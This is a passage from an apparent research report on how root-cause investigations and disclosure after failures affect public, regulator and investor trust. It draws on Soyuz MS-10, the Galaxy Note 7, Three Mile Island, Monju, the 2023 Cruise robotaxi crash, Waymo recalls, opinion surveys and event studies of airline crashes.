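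There is narrower evidence that openness produces even a relative gain in willingness to use the product. It comes from cases where speakers had admitted uncertainty before the disappointing result. Admitting actual drawbacks made people less willing to have the vaccine. So after an openly handled failure, a poll could find that trust in an airline had not fallen but fewer people wanted to fly in its new aircraft.

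## What does a fast root-cause investigation add?

Admitting a flaw can make people trust an operator more but still leave them less willing to use its product. Finding the root cause lets the operator remove the flaw. In the air taxi example, disclosure brought the fatal risk below its starting level only if an honest operator's repair removed at least about 45 per cent of the failure rate. Passengers can't measure this reduction themselves, so they depend on what the investigation allows them, or people they trust, to check.

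### The steps, and what outsiders can check

NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003), a presentation for the agency's staff, separates the proximate cause of a failure, which directly produces it, from the root causes behind it. In its example, a fuse blows and the lights go out. Someone can replace the fuse or repair the wire that shorted. But if the wire wore out because the maintenance budget was too small, other systems will fail for the same reason. NASA therefore tells investigators to keep asking "why" until they reach the organisation's own decisions or run out of data.

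Investigators must first make things safe and preserve the evidence. In *Root Cause Investigation (RCI) Best Practices Guide Product Overview*, a summary of advice from American space companies, Duphily (2014) warns against repairing the failed machine at once, because the repair may destroy clues. Investigators then build a timeline and draw a fault tree, with the failure at the top, its possible direct causes on the branches below, and the possible causes of each of those below that. They cross out a branch only when they have solid data against it. If the accident destroyed the evidence, they may have to call a cause "probable", meaning that more evidence supports it than contradicts it.

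Investigators then try to reproduce the fault, repair it and show that the repair works. Each step gives outsiders something to check if the operator publishes it.

| Step | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Preserve the evidence | Whether the failed part still exists for someone else to examine |
| Build a timeline | Whether it matches video, recorded data and witnesses |
| Draw a fault tree | Whether the investigators missed a cause, or dismissed one without evidence |
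| Reproduce the fault | Whether the supposed cause produces the same failure, and how often |
| Fix it | Whether the change removes the cause, and which other machines need it |
| Show that the fix works | Whether repaired machines pass tests that faulty ones fail |
| Publish | Whether the account includes facts that harm the operator |

Few members of the public will read a published fault tree, but regulators, rival engineers and journalists may, and they could find a mistake in it. Publishing one is evidence of an operator's honesty partly because the operator takes that risk.

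Even a formal inquiry can miss the cause. Duphily describes a rocket whose fairing, the shell that protects its satellite, failed to separate in February 2009. Investigators named four possible root causes, and corrective action followed. In March 2011, a fairing again failed to separate.

### Soyuz MS-10: three weeks to a cause

On 11 October 2018 the Russian cosmonaut Aleksey Ovchinin and the American astronaut Nick Hague took off from Baikonur, in Kazakhstan, for the International Space Station. Bergin (2018) describes the failure that followed in *Soyuz MS-10 abort caused by sensor failure at booster separation*. The rocket's four side boosters began to separate 117.8 seconds after launch. A valve at the top of each should have released oxygen to push the booster clear, but one booster's sensor failed to trigger its valve. That booster slid down the rocket's core and ruptured a fuel-system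 tank. When the rocket had swung more than seven degrees off course, the flight computer shut it down and fired thrusters that pulled the crew's capsule free. All this took less than four seconds. Both men landed safely about 20 minutes after launch.

Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, immediately set up a commission, which announced the cause on 1 November, three weeks after the abort. According to SpaceNews, the sensor had a 6-degree bend, which the investigators traced to the rocket's assembly at Baikonur.

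Roscosmos also published slides of the damaged sensor and the recovered booster, and onboard video of the collision. Outsiders could compare this evidence with what they had already seen. For example, television viewers had seen gas escaping from the booster, which seemed to contradict the claim that its valve had stayed shut. The investigators said the collision had forced the valve open.

The inquiry was fast partly because the failed booster had come down on land in good enough condition to examine. Duphily notes that investigators of failures on the ground often confirm the root cause quickly because they have the hardware. NASA had no hardware to examine when it investigated the loss of its Mars probes.

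The public account was also incomplete. The chief investigator, Oleg Skorobogatov, called the conclusion "proven and confirmed", but CBS News' *Russians blame Soyuz launch abort on "deformed" sensor* notes that he did not say how the sensor came to be bent. By NASA's definition, the root cause would be whatever allowed someone to bend the sensor and allowed the rocket to leave the assembly hall without anyone noticing, rather than the bent sensor itself.

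Two more Soyuz rockets might have had the same defect, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Soyuz Rocket Failure Caused by Damaged Sensor* (2018). Engineers took apart and reassembled two that were about to fly, and the commission introduced new checks. A military Soyuz had already flown without trouble in late October, and Roscosmos and its partners scheduled three more uncrewed launches before the next crew. Inspecting the sensors was a better test than these flights. Almost every Soyuz had separated from its boosters properly before the new checks, so a few more successes were likely whether or not the checks worked.

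The next crew launched on 3 December, 53 days after the abort. Ovchinin and Hague flew on another Soyuz the following March.

### Whose confidence did the Soyuz inquiry restore?

On 25 October, a week before the commission announced its findings, NASA's administrator, Jim Bridenstine, said in a speech that Roscosmos had been "very transparent with NASA" and that he was "very confident" of another launch in December. NASA had its own team working alongside the Russian investigators, so his confidence rested on information that the public did not yet have. Once the findings were out, NASA declined to comment on the details and said that its team would inform the agency's own decision on whether the next flight was ready, but the European Space Agency called the investigation "thorough" (ESA, 2018).

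These partners were well informed, but they also needed the rocket. Malpas (2018), in *Soyuz launch failed due to assembly problem*, notes that Russia was then the only country able to carry astronauts to the station. Hague had no other way to get there, so his return to the Soyuz shows that he was willing to accept the risk, but not that he thought it was smaller than before.

The partners also had better reason than most to count the abort in the rocket's favour, because they could judge whether the escape system had worked as designed or the crew had been lucky. Someone who just saw the headlines learned only that a rocket had failed with two people on board. The speeches and launch decisions therefore show that experts stayed confident, but not whether ordinary Russians or Americans did.

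### Galaxy Note 7: a fix before the cause

Samsung began selling the Galaxy Note 7 in August 2016, and some of the phones soon caught fire. According to eWEEK, which drew on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, laboratory scans of some faulty phones showed bulges in batteries made by an affiliate, Samsung SDI, but not in those made by another supplier. The laboratory could not explain the bulges, and the result was not "a definitive answer". Samsung's executives recalled the phones anyway and hurried out replacements.

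The formal American recall, on 15 September, covered a million phones. Customers could get a refund or a replacement, including a new Note 7 "with a different battery", according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) notice *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones*. Some of the new phones caught fire too. Samsung ended production for good on 11 October, and two days later a second recall covered all 1.9 million phones sold in the United States. By then, Samsung had received 96 American reports of overheating, 23 of them since the first recall, and 13 reports of burns, according to CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016). The commission's chairman, Elliot Kaye, complained that customers who had exchanged their phones were "now at risk again".

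After that, Samsung could not say what was wrong. Pendergrass (2016), in *Samsung Made the Right Call Killing the Galaxy Note 7*, considered this the most debilitating problem a company in a crisis can have. A "fixed" phone that catches fire is also like the robot that promised to do better, failed again, and lost extra trust as a result.

The fault was hard to find because it was rare. There were 96 reports from 1.9 million phones, or about 1 in 20,000. If that was the true rate, a test of 1,000 phones would have had a 95 per cent chance of producing no failures, even if nothing had been fixed. A test of 200,000 would have produced about ten, enough for investigators to compare.

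According to Samsung's *Our safety promise*, 700 engineers spent months testing more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries in the company's second investigation. Samsung also asked three outside testing firms, UL, Exponent and TÜV Rheinland, for their own analysis, and executives from all three joined it on stage when it announced the results on 23 January 2017.

The phones' batteries had two separate faults, according to The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017). The first kind of battery had a design flaw in one corner that bent the electrodes and caused a short circuit. Batteries from the second supplier had a welding defect that also caused short circuits. The hasty diagnosis was right that the first batteries were faulty, but Samsung wrongly treated this as evidence that the second supplier's batteries were safe. Only a large test of the replacement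 phones could have shown whether they were.

The January findings attributed the fires in replacement phones to a welding defect, but they did not explain why Samsung shipped those phones before understanding the first fires. MIT Technology Review's *Samsung Explains the Details Behind the Galaxy Note 7's Fiery End* reports that commentators thought the company's management style might have contributed to the failure.

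### What the surveys of Samsung found

The failed fix endangered customers and cost Samsung the phone, but surveys disagree about how much the episode damaged its reputation.

Even before the replacements failed, only 18 per cent of Note 7 owners planned to get a corrected Note 7, according to a poll reported by Fortune (2016) that September. Another 21 per cent preferred a different Samsung and 26 per cent an iPhone. The new phones were in short supply, though, so some owners may not have wanted to wait.

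The most reassuring results for Samsung come from Ipsos' *Samsung Galaxy* (2016), a poll of about 7,500 American adults from 26 October to 9 November, soon after the second recall. In it, 23 per cent said they would not consider buying a Samsung phone, the same share as for Apple. Fortune's *Survey Suggests Galaxy Note 7 Recall Did Not Damage Samsung Brand* (2016) reports that 27 per cent of people who knew about the recall would look first at a Samsung, compared with 25 per cent of those who did not.

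That comparison can't show that the recall did no harm, because people who follow phone news were probably more likely both to have heard of the recall and to want a Samsung already. The poll also found that 23 per cent of respondents thought Samsung phones were less safe than others, while 12 per cent thought they were safer. Without an earlier poll, nobody can tell how much of that doubt was new.

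The pollster Harris ranks the reputations of well-known companies in the United States every year, and its results look much worse. The ranks for 2015 to 2017 come from Engadget's *Samsung's US reputation plummets after Note 7 mess* (2017), and the last two come from TWICE, a trade publication.

| Ranking | Samsung's place | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3rd | Before the Note 7 |
| 2016 | 7th | Before the Note 7 |
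| 2017 | 49th | Interviews after both recalls, before the cause was known |
| 2018 | 35th | About a year after the findings |
| 2019 | 7th | About two years after the findings |

The fall of 42 places exaggerates the change in opinion, because many companies have similar scores. According to ITBusiness.ca's *Samsung plunges in American corporate reputation survey*, Samsung's score fell about 7 per cent, from 80.44 to 75.17. Harris also asks about matters such as social responsibility and the workplace. Engadget lists the arrest of Samsung's heir apparent, Lee Jae-yong, among the causes of the fall. The arrest came two months after the interviews, but the bribery scandal behind it was already in the news. Someone could think less of Samsung as a company and still want its next phone, so the Harris and Ipsos results may both be right.

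Both polls preceded the January findings, so neither can show whether the investigation helped. In the later rankings, Samsung returned to 7th place but did not rise above its rank before the failure. It is doubtful how much of this recovery the investigation caused. Between 2018 and 2019, Samsung rose 28 places, but Sony rose 21 and LG rose 10 without having a failure like the Note 7 to recover from. Americans seem to have warmed to several electronics makers at once.

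### Investigating oneself

An operator can usually start an investigation sooner than anyone else because it has the designs, the test equipment and the engineers who know the machine. But it also has an interest in blaming a part or a supplier rather than its own managers.

Fortune (2016) reported that before the fires, Samsung was the only maker selling phones through the biggest American carriers to certify its batteries in its own laboratory. Samsung also began the first recall without going through the regulator's formal process, which may have kept officials from learning more about the root cause, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Android Authority. Samsung later brought in three outside firms, which made the findings more credible, but it chose the firms and hosted the press conference.

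Congress separated the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) from the Department of Transportation in 1974 because, according to Airways, the board might have to investigate the regulators themselves. Its five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the probable cause of major accidents. The board still needs the companies' knowledge, so it lets manufacturers and airlines join an investigation as "parties". They may send technical experts, but not lawyers, and they check the factual reports for accuracy before these go into a public file. An older manual from the U.S. Coast Guard says that the NTSB's staff then analyse the cause without the parties, although each company may submit its own conclusions in writing. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's conclusions with the board's.

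An independent investigation can find causes that an operator would rather not look for. In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre as it carried two astronauts towards the space station. It docked safely, but NASA later brought it home empty and the astronauts returned in another spacecraft. An independent team appointed by NASA in February 2025 examined the decisions as well as the hardware. Its partly redacted report, published a year later, found leadership mistakes and "cultural breakdowns". SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) says that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, called the agency's own decision-making and leadership the "most troubling" failures. Engineers were still working on the technical root cause at the time. By contrast, the Soyuz commission had named the faulty part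 within three weeks but left the organisation's role unexplained.

None of these cases tests whether people trust an independent finding more than a company's own, though it seems natural that they would. A researcher could test this by giving two groups the same accident report, one with the company's name on the cover and the other with the safety board's. The accountant experiments come closest, because an official ruling that cleared the candidate made students more willing to hire her than her denial alone did. But the students never saw an employer's internal verdict to compare with the official one.

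An independent inquiry may also lower confidence in the operator. The Columbia inquiry probably did when it reported that NASA had flown the shuttle with a known fault. If investigators were never free to reach such conclusions, the public would have little reason to trust their favourable ones.

### When to hurry

NTSB investigations are slow compared with Soyuz ones. The board tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, and it tells reporters in *Media Resources* that it will not announce a cause at the scene. But it does release facts during the investigation. NTSB's *Aviation Accident* describes a preliminary report, a public file of evidence and then a final report with the cause. The board can also issue safety recommendations at any point.

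This works because a company can remove a danger before it can explain it. Samsung had good reason to recall its phones before it knew why they were catching fire. The analyst Jan Dawson noted that critics were attacking Samsung for being too slow even as it drew hasty conclusions, but speed was essential only for the recall. Another analyst, Ezra Gottheil, told eWEEK that Samsung should then have lent customers a different model until it had identified the fault and tested the correction. That would have been expensive, but it would have given Samsung time to investigate.

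Speed and thoroughness conflict more directly when an operator has to decide whether to resume service. The space station had a smaller crew until Soyuz flights resumed, but a longer inquiry might have shown how the sensor got bent. Duphily lists schedule pressure and a "rush to judgment" among the reasons that investigators miss the true cause. NASA's advice to leave doubtful branches on the fault tree also adds work, since someone has to test each one.

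While the investigation continues, an early diagnosis is probably safer if the operator calls it "probable" and says which tests remain, just as a range did less damage than a confident estimate when the vaccine disappointed. If the operator says nothing until the end, outsiders can't distinguish a careful inquiry from stalling. Releasing the timeline and test results as they become available helps them tell the difference.

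## What happens when a non-fatal failure is hidden or badly explained?

After accidents involving the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, Japan's Monju reactor in 1995 and the robotaxi company Cruise in 2023, the first accounts were incomplete or false. None of the accidents killed anyone, but American support for new reactors fell, Monju hardly ran again, and Cruise's robotaxi service closed. It is hard to show that poor handling caused these losses, because each accident also exposed a real fault and each technology already had other problems.

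### Three Mile Island's contradictory first days

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, and then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. The operators thought the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

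That morning Metropolitan Edison, the company running the plant, said it expected no significant radiation outside the plant. Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that everything was under control. By late afternoon he had learned that the plant had been venting radioactive steam, and he told reporters that the situation was more complex than the company had first led people to believe.

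Two days later, federal officials added to the confusion. A helicopter crew measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above a vent at the plant. Staff at the headquarters of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought levels on the ground outside were similar, and recommended an evacuation. The governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, and roughly 140,000 people left the area. Over the weekend NRC officials warned that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, before realising that it held too little oxygen to do so.

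The NRC later estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average radiation dose of about 1 millirem, roughly a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

President Carter's commission of inquiry found confusion rather than a systematic cover-up. No one could have given a full account that week, because engineers did not see how badly the core was damaged until they lowered cameras into it years later. In 1984, however, Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal charge, and no contest to six more, in a case about falsified leak tests from before the accident.

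### Did one accident turn Americans against nuclear power?

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) use Three Mile Island as an example of how a single failure can harden scepticism. They write that opposition to nuclear power rose steadily after the accident and that public sentiment took more than forty years to recover.

Polls by CBS News, some of them with *The New York Times*, asked Americans whether they approved of building more nuclear plants.

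| Poll | Approved (per cent) | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 1977 | 69 | |
| April 1979 | 46 | Three Mile Island |
| 1986 | 34 | The Chernobyl disaster |
| 2008 | 57 | |
| March 2011 | 43 | The Fukushima disaster |

The 23-point fall between the first two polls is far too large to be chance, and the accident is the obvious explanation. But the polls were 21 months apart, so some of the fall may have come before the accident. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had also opened 12 days before it.

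The forty-year recovery is weaker evidence because those years included two much worse accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Approval had regained 11 of the 23 points by 2008, then fell again after Fukushima. No one can say how quickly it would have recovered from Three Mile Island alone.

The claim fits the industry's decisions less well. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates and building costs had risen. The 1979 accident came after orders had collapsed, so it can't have caused the collapse, although the stricter rules that followed probably made a revival less likely. Utilities also finished about 50 reactors after the accident that they had already planned or begun. The accident seems to have reduced public support for nuclear power a good deal, but it was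 not the main reason utilities stopped ordering reactors.

People seem to have lost trust in the operator too. The plant's other reactor was shut for refuelling on the day of the accident and was undamaged, but it did not restart until October 1985. In 1982, voters in three nearby counties opposed restarting it by about two to one. They may have distrusted the company, or simply feared a second accident.

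### Monju's edited video

Monju, on the Sea of Japan coast, was a prototype fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. Liquid sodium, which burns in air, cooled the reactor. On 8 December 1995 the casing of a temperature sensor snapped off inside a pipe after repeated vibration, and about 640 kilograms of sodium leaked and caught fire. The leak was in a secondary circuit, where the sodium was not radioactive, and it injured nobody.

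The operator, a state corporation known as PNC, released a video of the damaged room that left out the worst scenes. Before the end of the month, it had to admit that it had cut the footage and hidden an earlier tape. The scandal then drew at least as much attention as the fire.

Engineers knew the root cause and could redesign the sensors, but Monju stayed shut for more than 14 years. It restarted in May 2010. That August, a three-tonne fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. Inspectors later found that the operator had failed to check about 10,000 components on time, and in 2013 the regulator barred it from preparing for another restart. The government decided in December 2016 to dismantle the reactor, which had run for only about 250 days and cost more than a trillion yen.

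A leak that harmed no one would not normally close a reactor for 14 years, so the concealment probably lengthened the delay, though other factors contributed. In 1997 PNC made false reports about a fire at another of its plants, and local residents fought Monju's licence in court until 2005. Other countries had meanwhile given up on fast breeders, largely because of their cost. Distrust of PNC did not stop Japanese utilities from opening conventional reactors during those years.

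### What Cruise showed and told officials

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with critical injuries.

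The fullest account of what followed is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors.

Early news stories blamed Cruise's car and did not mention the Nissan, so Cruise had an error to correct. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". That night, Cruise began showing journalists a 21-second clip that ended just before its car hit the woman. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that managers knew about the dragging at that point. But at 3:45 a.m. an engineer described it in a company-wide chat, and by the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees had been told. Cruise still did not correct what it had told the press.

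| Audience | What Cruise showed | What Cruise told them about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman | Nothing |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full 45-second video, on 3 October | Discussed it fully, according to Cruise employees |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator | The full video on 3 October, but the dragging did not play; a copy followed the same day | Nothing at the meeting, or in written reports on 3 and 11 October |
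| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars | Disputed for 3 October; the full video on 13 October | Nothing at the meeting on 3 October |
| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides | Nothing at first; Cruise employees say that it declined an offer to see the video | Not the full details for 15 days, according to the commission |

Cruise planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would ask about anything they noticed, but a poor internet connection spoiled the plan. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the whole video. Quinn Emanuel thought this more likely but could not prove it, and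 thought the dispute didn't matter because Cruise had never told the DMV in words that its car had dragged the woman.

Some employees recognised the omission at the time. One interviewee had heard that a colleague left the DMV meeting saying "we dodged a bullet". The DMV asked for more footage, and three days later Cruise showed it a longer video that left out the camera angles that most clearly showed the impact and the dragging. Officials insisted on the original, and Cruise uploaded it that afternoon.

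Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. That finding calls for caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's, and contains almost nothing about Cruise's dealings with GM.

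In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, shows that the charge concerned the written report. In its meetings with the agency, Cruise had at least tried to play the video. The concealment was odd because, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency received the full video before it received the written report that omitted the dragging.

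### What the crash cost Cruise

On 24 October, three weeks after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test driverless cars and to carry the public in them (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise then stopped driving nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to update their software. Engineers at the consulting firm Exponent found that the car had dragged the victim because it misclassified the collision, according to Cruise's summary of their findings. It classed the collision as a side impact and pulled over, as it was programmed to do, when it should have made an emergency stop.

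The chief executive resigned, nine other people left over the company's response, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its workforce, as Fortune (2024) reported. The financial penalties were small:

- The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the California Public Utilities Commission had asked it to explain why it should not pay more.
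- NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- The criminal fine was $500,000, under an agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

Together these come to about $2.1 million, or 0.06 per cent of the $3.48 billion operating loss that Cruise made in 2023.

During 2024 Cruise returned to the road, first with human drivers and then with people supervising the software. It had not resumed driverless rides when GM ended its funding on 10 December 2024. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *GM scraps Cruise's robotaxi service* (2024), GM cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* adds that the business was "full of reputational pitfalls" for GM, and that its rival Waymo was expanding into more cities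 at the time. Investors and regulators had evidently not given up on robotaxis in general.

### Why friendly comments on X prove little

A 2026 study seems to show that the public took Cruise's messages well. Testa, Ciacci and colleagues, in *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, collected all 29 posts the company made on X between the crash and June 2024, and 433 public comments on them. They sorted the posts by strategy, such as blaming someone else or announcing corrective action, and used software to score the comments. About 59 per cent were positive, 21 per cent negative and 20 per cent neutral.

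Comments were favourable in October 2023, when Cruise was mostly blaming the Nissan's driver. They turned negative in April 2024, after Cruise had posted nothing for five months, and recovered from mid-May as it wrote about improvements and new leaders. Testa and colleagues conclude that messages suited to the stage of the crisis and to the public's view of who was responsible were associated with favourable comments, though they say this doesn't prove the messages worked.

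The scores are doubtful because the software looked words up in a list that links each one to emotions, a method that handles sarcasm badly. A comment such as "Great, another safe and trustworthy robot" would probably count as positive. When the researchers read the comments and sorted them by theme, the results for early October were much less favourable. Commenters blamed the car in about 27 per cent of the material, blamed humans in 20 per cent, and asked Cruise for more information in 18 per cent.

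People who comment on a robotaxi company's posts are also an unusual group. Many are probably enthusiasts, investors or committed opponents, and most San Franciscans never saw the posts. Nearly two-thirds of the comments came on two days, 24 and 27 October, right after the suspension. Some positive comments may have defended driverless cars against regulators rather than expressed trust in Cruise. The study has no comments from before the crash, so it cannot show whether opinion rose or fell.

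The method also does not test whether a post was true. One post that the researchers counted as corrective action said that Cruise had promptly shared information, including the full video, with all three regulators. That is hard to reconcile with the DMV's account, or with Cruise employees' statement that the utilities commission had declined to watch the video. Favourable comments on a misleading post would be evidence that it had misled people.

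### Waymo's crashes and recalls

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has also had failures. In May 2025 it recalled the software in about 1,200 cars after a series of low-speed collisions with gates and chains, none of which hurt anyone. It had already installed the fix by then.

Waymo issued its next recall in December 2025, for the software in about 3,000 cars, because some had driven past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, said cars had kept passing stopped buses after Waymo updated the software in November. Like Samsung with its replacement phones, Waymo had announced a repair before establishing that it worked.

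On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said it contacted NHTSA the same day, and it published its own account within a week. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before the impact, and an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Investigators can check the car's speed against its data, but the estimate for a human driver comes from Waymo's own model of how people drive and makes the company look better. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo continued to carry passengers.

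Waymo was more open than Cruise, but that may not be why it kept its permits. The child in Santa Monica was much less badly hurt than the woman in San Francisco, and the Waymo car did not drag anyone. Cruise had also been in trouble before its crash. That August, the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

There is little sign that Waymo's conduct has won over people who don't use it. A University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May 2026, found that only 5 per cent had recently used a driverless taxi and that most doubted that such taxis were safe (MyNewsLA, *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars*, 2026). Nationally, Americans may be warming to self-driving cars, though many are not ready to hand over the driving completely (Broderick, *More Americans are open to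 robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, 2026).

### Fear of self-driving cars since 2017

The American Automobile Association (AAA) regularly asks American drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. The figures for 2017 and 2018 come from Korosec's *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (2018), those for 2022 to 2024 from Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles*, and the last figure from *AAA*, a report by the local radio station KQAK.

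| AAA survey | Afraid (per cent) | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78 | |
| December 2017 | 63 | |
| April 2018 | 73 | Weeks after a fatal Uber crash |
| 2022 | 55 | |
| 2023 | 68 | Months before the Cruise crash |
| 2024 | 66 | Months after the Cruise crash |
| 2025 | 61 | |

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Fear rose 10 points between surveys taken before and after her death, and 15 points among millennials. The April survey included about 1,000 people, so a 10-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but other accidents involving automated driving were also in the news that spring.

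Public fear of the technology did not rise after the Cruise crash, whatever the company lost with its regulators. It was 68 per cent in the survey before the crash and 66 per cent in the one after, a difference small enough to be chance. The largest recent increase, from 55 to 68 per cent, came before the crash and has no single obvious cause.

Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that by 2025 the share who were afraid had dropped to 61 per cent, while the share who would trust a self-driving car had risen from 9 to 13 per cent. But a separate survey, the AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026), found that drivers became less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis over those years, and more comfortable with automated trains. It included only drivers who already knew something about vehicle automation,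 and it asked about comfort rather than fear, so both results may be right. People outside the United States are wary too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, Britons were the most uneasy, at 73 per cent.

### Was it the concealment or the crash?

The DMV suspended Cruise on two grounds. It said that the car's behaviour showed Cruise's vehicles were not safe for public use, and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by leaving out the dragging. The first ground would have applied even if Cruise had described everything on the first morning.

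The DMV knew on 3 October that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, and it let the service continue. It then discovered that the car had dragged her and that Cruise had not disclosed this. Because the evidence of danger and the evidence of concealment arrived together, the timing does not separate their effects.

Still, there are signs that the omission itself mattered. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV officials accused Cruise of misleading them, and a highway patrol official later told the company that his side felt "punked". All three fines were for what Cruise had failed to report rather than for the crash. If Cruise had told the DMV about the dragging on 3 October and stopped its cars until it had corrected the software, it might have faced a shorter suspension, or none. This is a guess, but it fits the experiments in which people forgave lapses of competence more readily than lapses of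 honesty.

Concealment explains only part of what Cruise lost. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year and might have closed anyway, and GM faced a well-funded competitor. Monju is stronger evidence that concealment does damage, because the leak itself did so little harm, but the reactor's final closure followed another accident and years of missed inspections. At Three Mile Island, the melting of half the core and a frightened evacuation would probably have reduced support for nuclear power even if every official had spoken clearly.

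The surveys suggest that the public and regulators may respond to different things. Fear rose after Uber's car killed Herzberg, but not after Cruise misled officials about a woman who survived. Most people probably remember whether someone died better than which agency saw which video, whereas a regulator has to rely on the operator's next report. Two crashes are too few to establish this, particularly as Herzberg was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. An experiment could test it by varying whether the victim in a crash story dies or is injured, and whether the company fully reports the crash or hides what happened. Participants would then be asked separately about the company and the technology.

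## How do investors react to accidents and to disclosure?

After the Cruise crash, regulators suspended the company's permits, but public fear of self-driving cars hardly changed. Shareholders also react to failures, and their reaction is easy to measure because shares trade every working day. But shareholders care mainly about what a company will earn, so openness that reassures the public can still lower the share price if it suggests the company will face large costs.

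### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's movement was due to a particular event. Researchers compare the share's daily returns with the market's over a period before the event. Marcus and Goodman (1991), in *Victims and Shareholders*, used the period from 244 to 6 trading days before each company announcement they studied. The comparison gives two numbers. Alpha is the share's usual return on a day when the market doesn't move, and beta is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by 1 per cent. Then:

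- expected return = alpha + (beta × market return)
- abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Suppose a company has an accident and its share price falls 5.4 per cent that day, while the market falls 0.5 per cent. If alpha is zero and beta is 1.2, the share price would have fallen 0.6 per cent anyway, so the abnormal return is −4.8 per cent. If the share price rises 1.3 per cent the next day and the market rises 0.5 per cent, the abnormal return is +0.7 per cent. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of days, and the total for these two days is −4.1 per cent.

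A short window can miss facts that emerge later, but a long one includes the effects of unrelated news and lets small daily errors add up. If the estimate of alpha is wrong by 0.02 percentage points a day, the total will be wrong by about 5 percentage points after 261 trading days, or roughly a year.

### Airline crashes

Airline crashes suit this method because they are sudden and their timing is known to the minute. Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991) reviewed the early studies, including one by Borenstein and Zimmerman and one by Mitchell and Maloney. The latter, *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), separated crashes caused by pilot error from those in which the airline was not at fault.

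| Study | Crashes | Abnormal return, first day | First two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1962–85 | 62 | −1.3% | −1.5% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, 1964–87: pilot error | 34 | −1.6% | −2.3% |
| Mitchell and Maloney, 1964–87: airline not at fault | 22 | About half as large | About half as large |

Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not penalise an airline for a crash it did not cause. Rose was more cautious, because the estimates for blameless airlines were imprecise and a statistical test could not rule out that investors react the same way whether or not the airline was at fault. The result is consistent with the drone experiment, where a company lost less trust if readers blamed the wind, but it is weak evidence.

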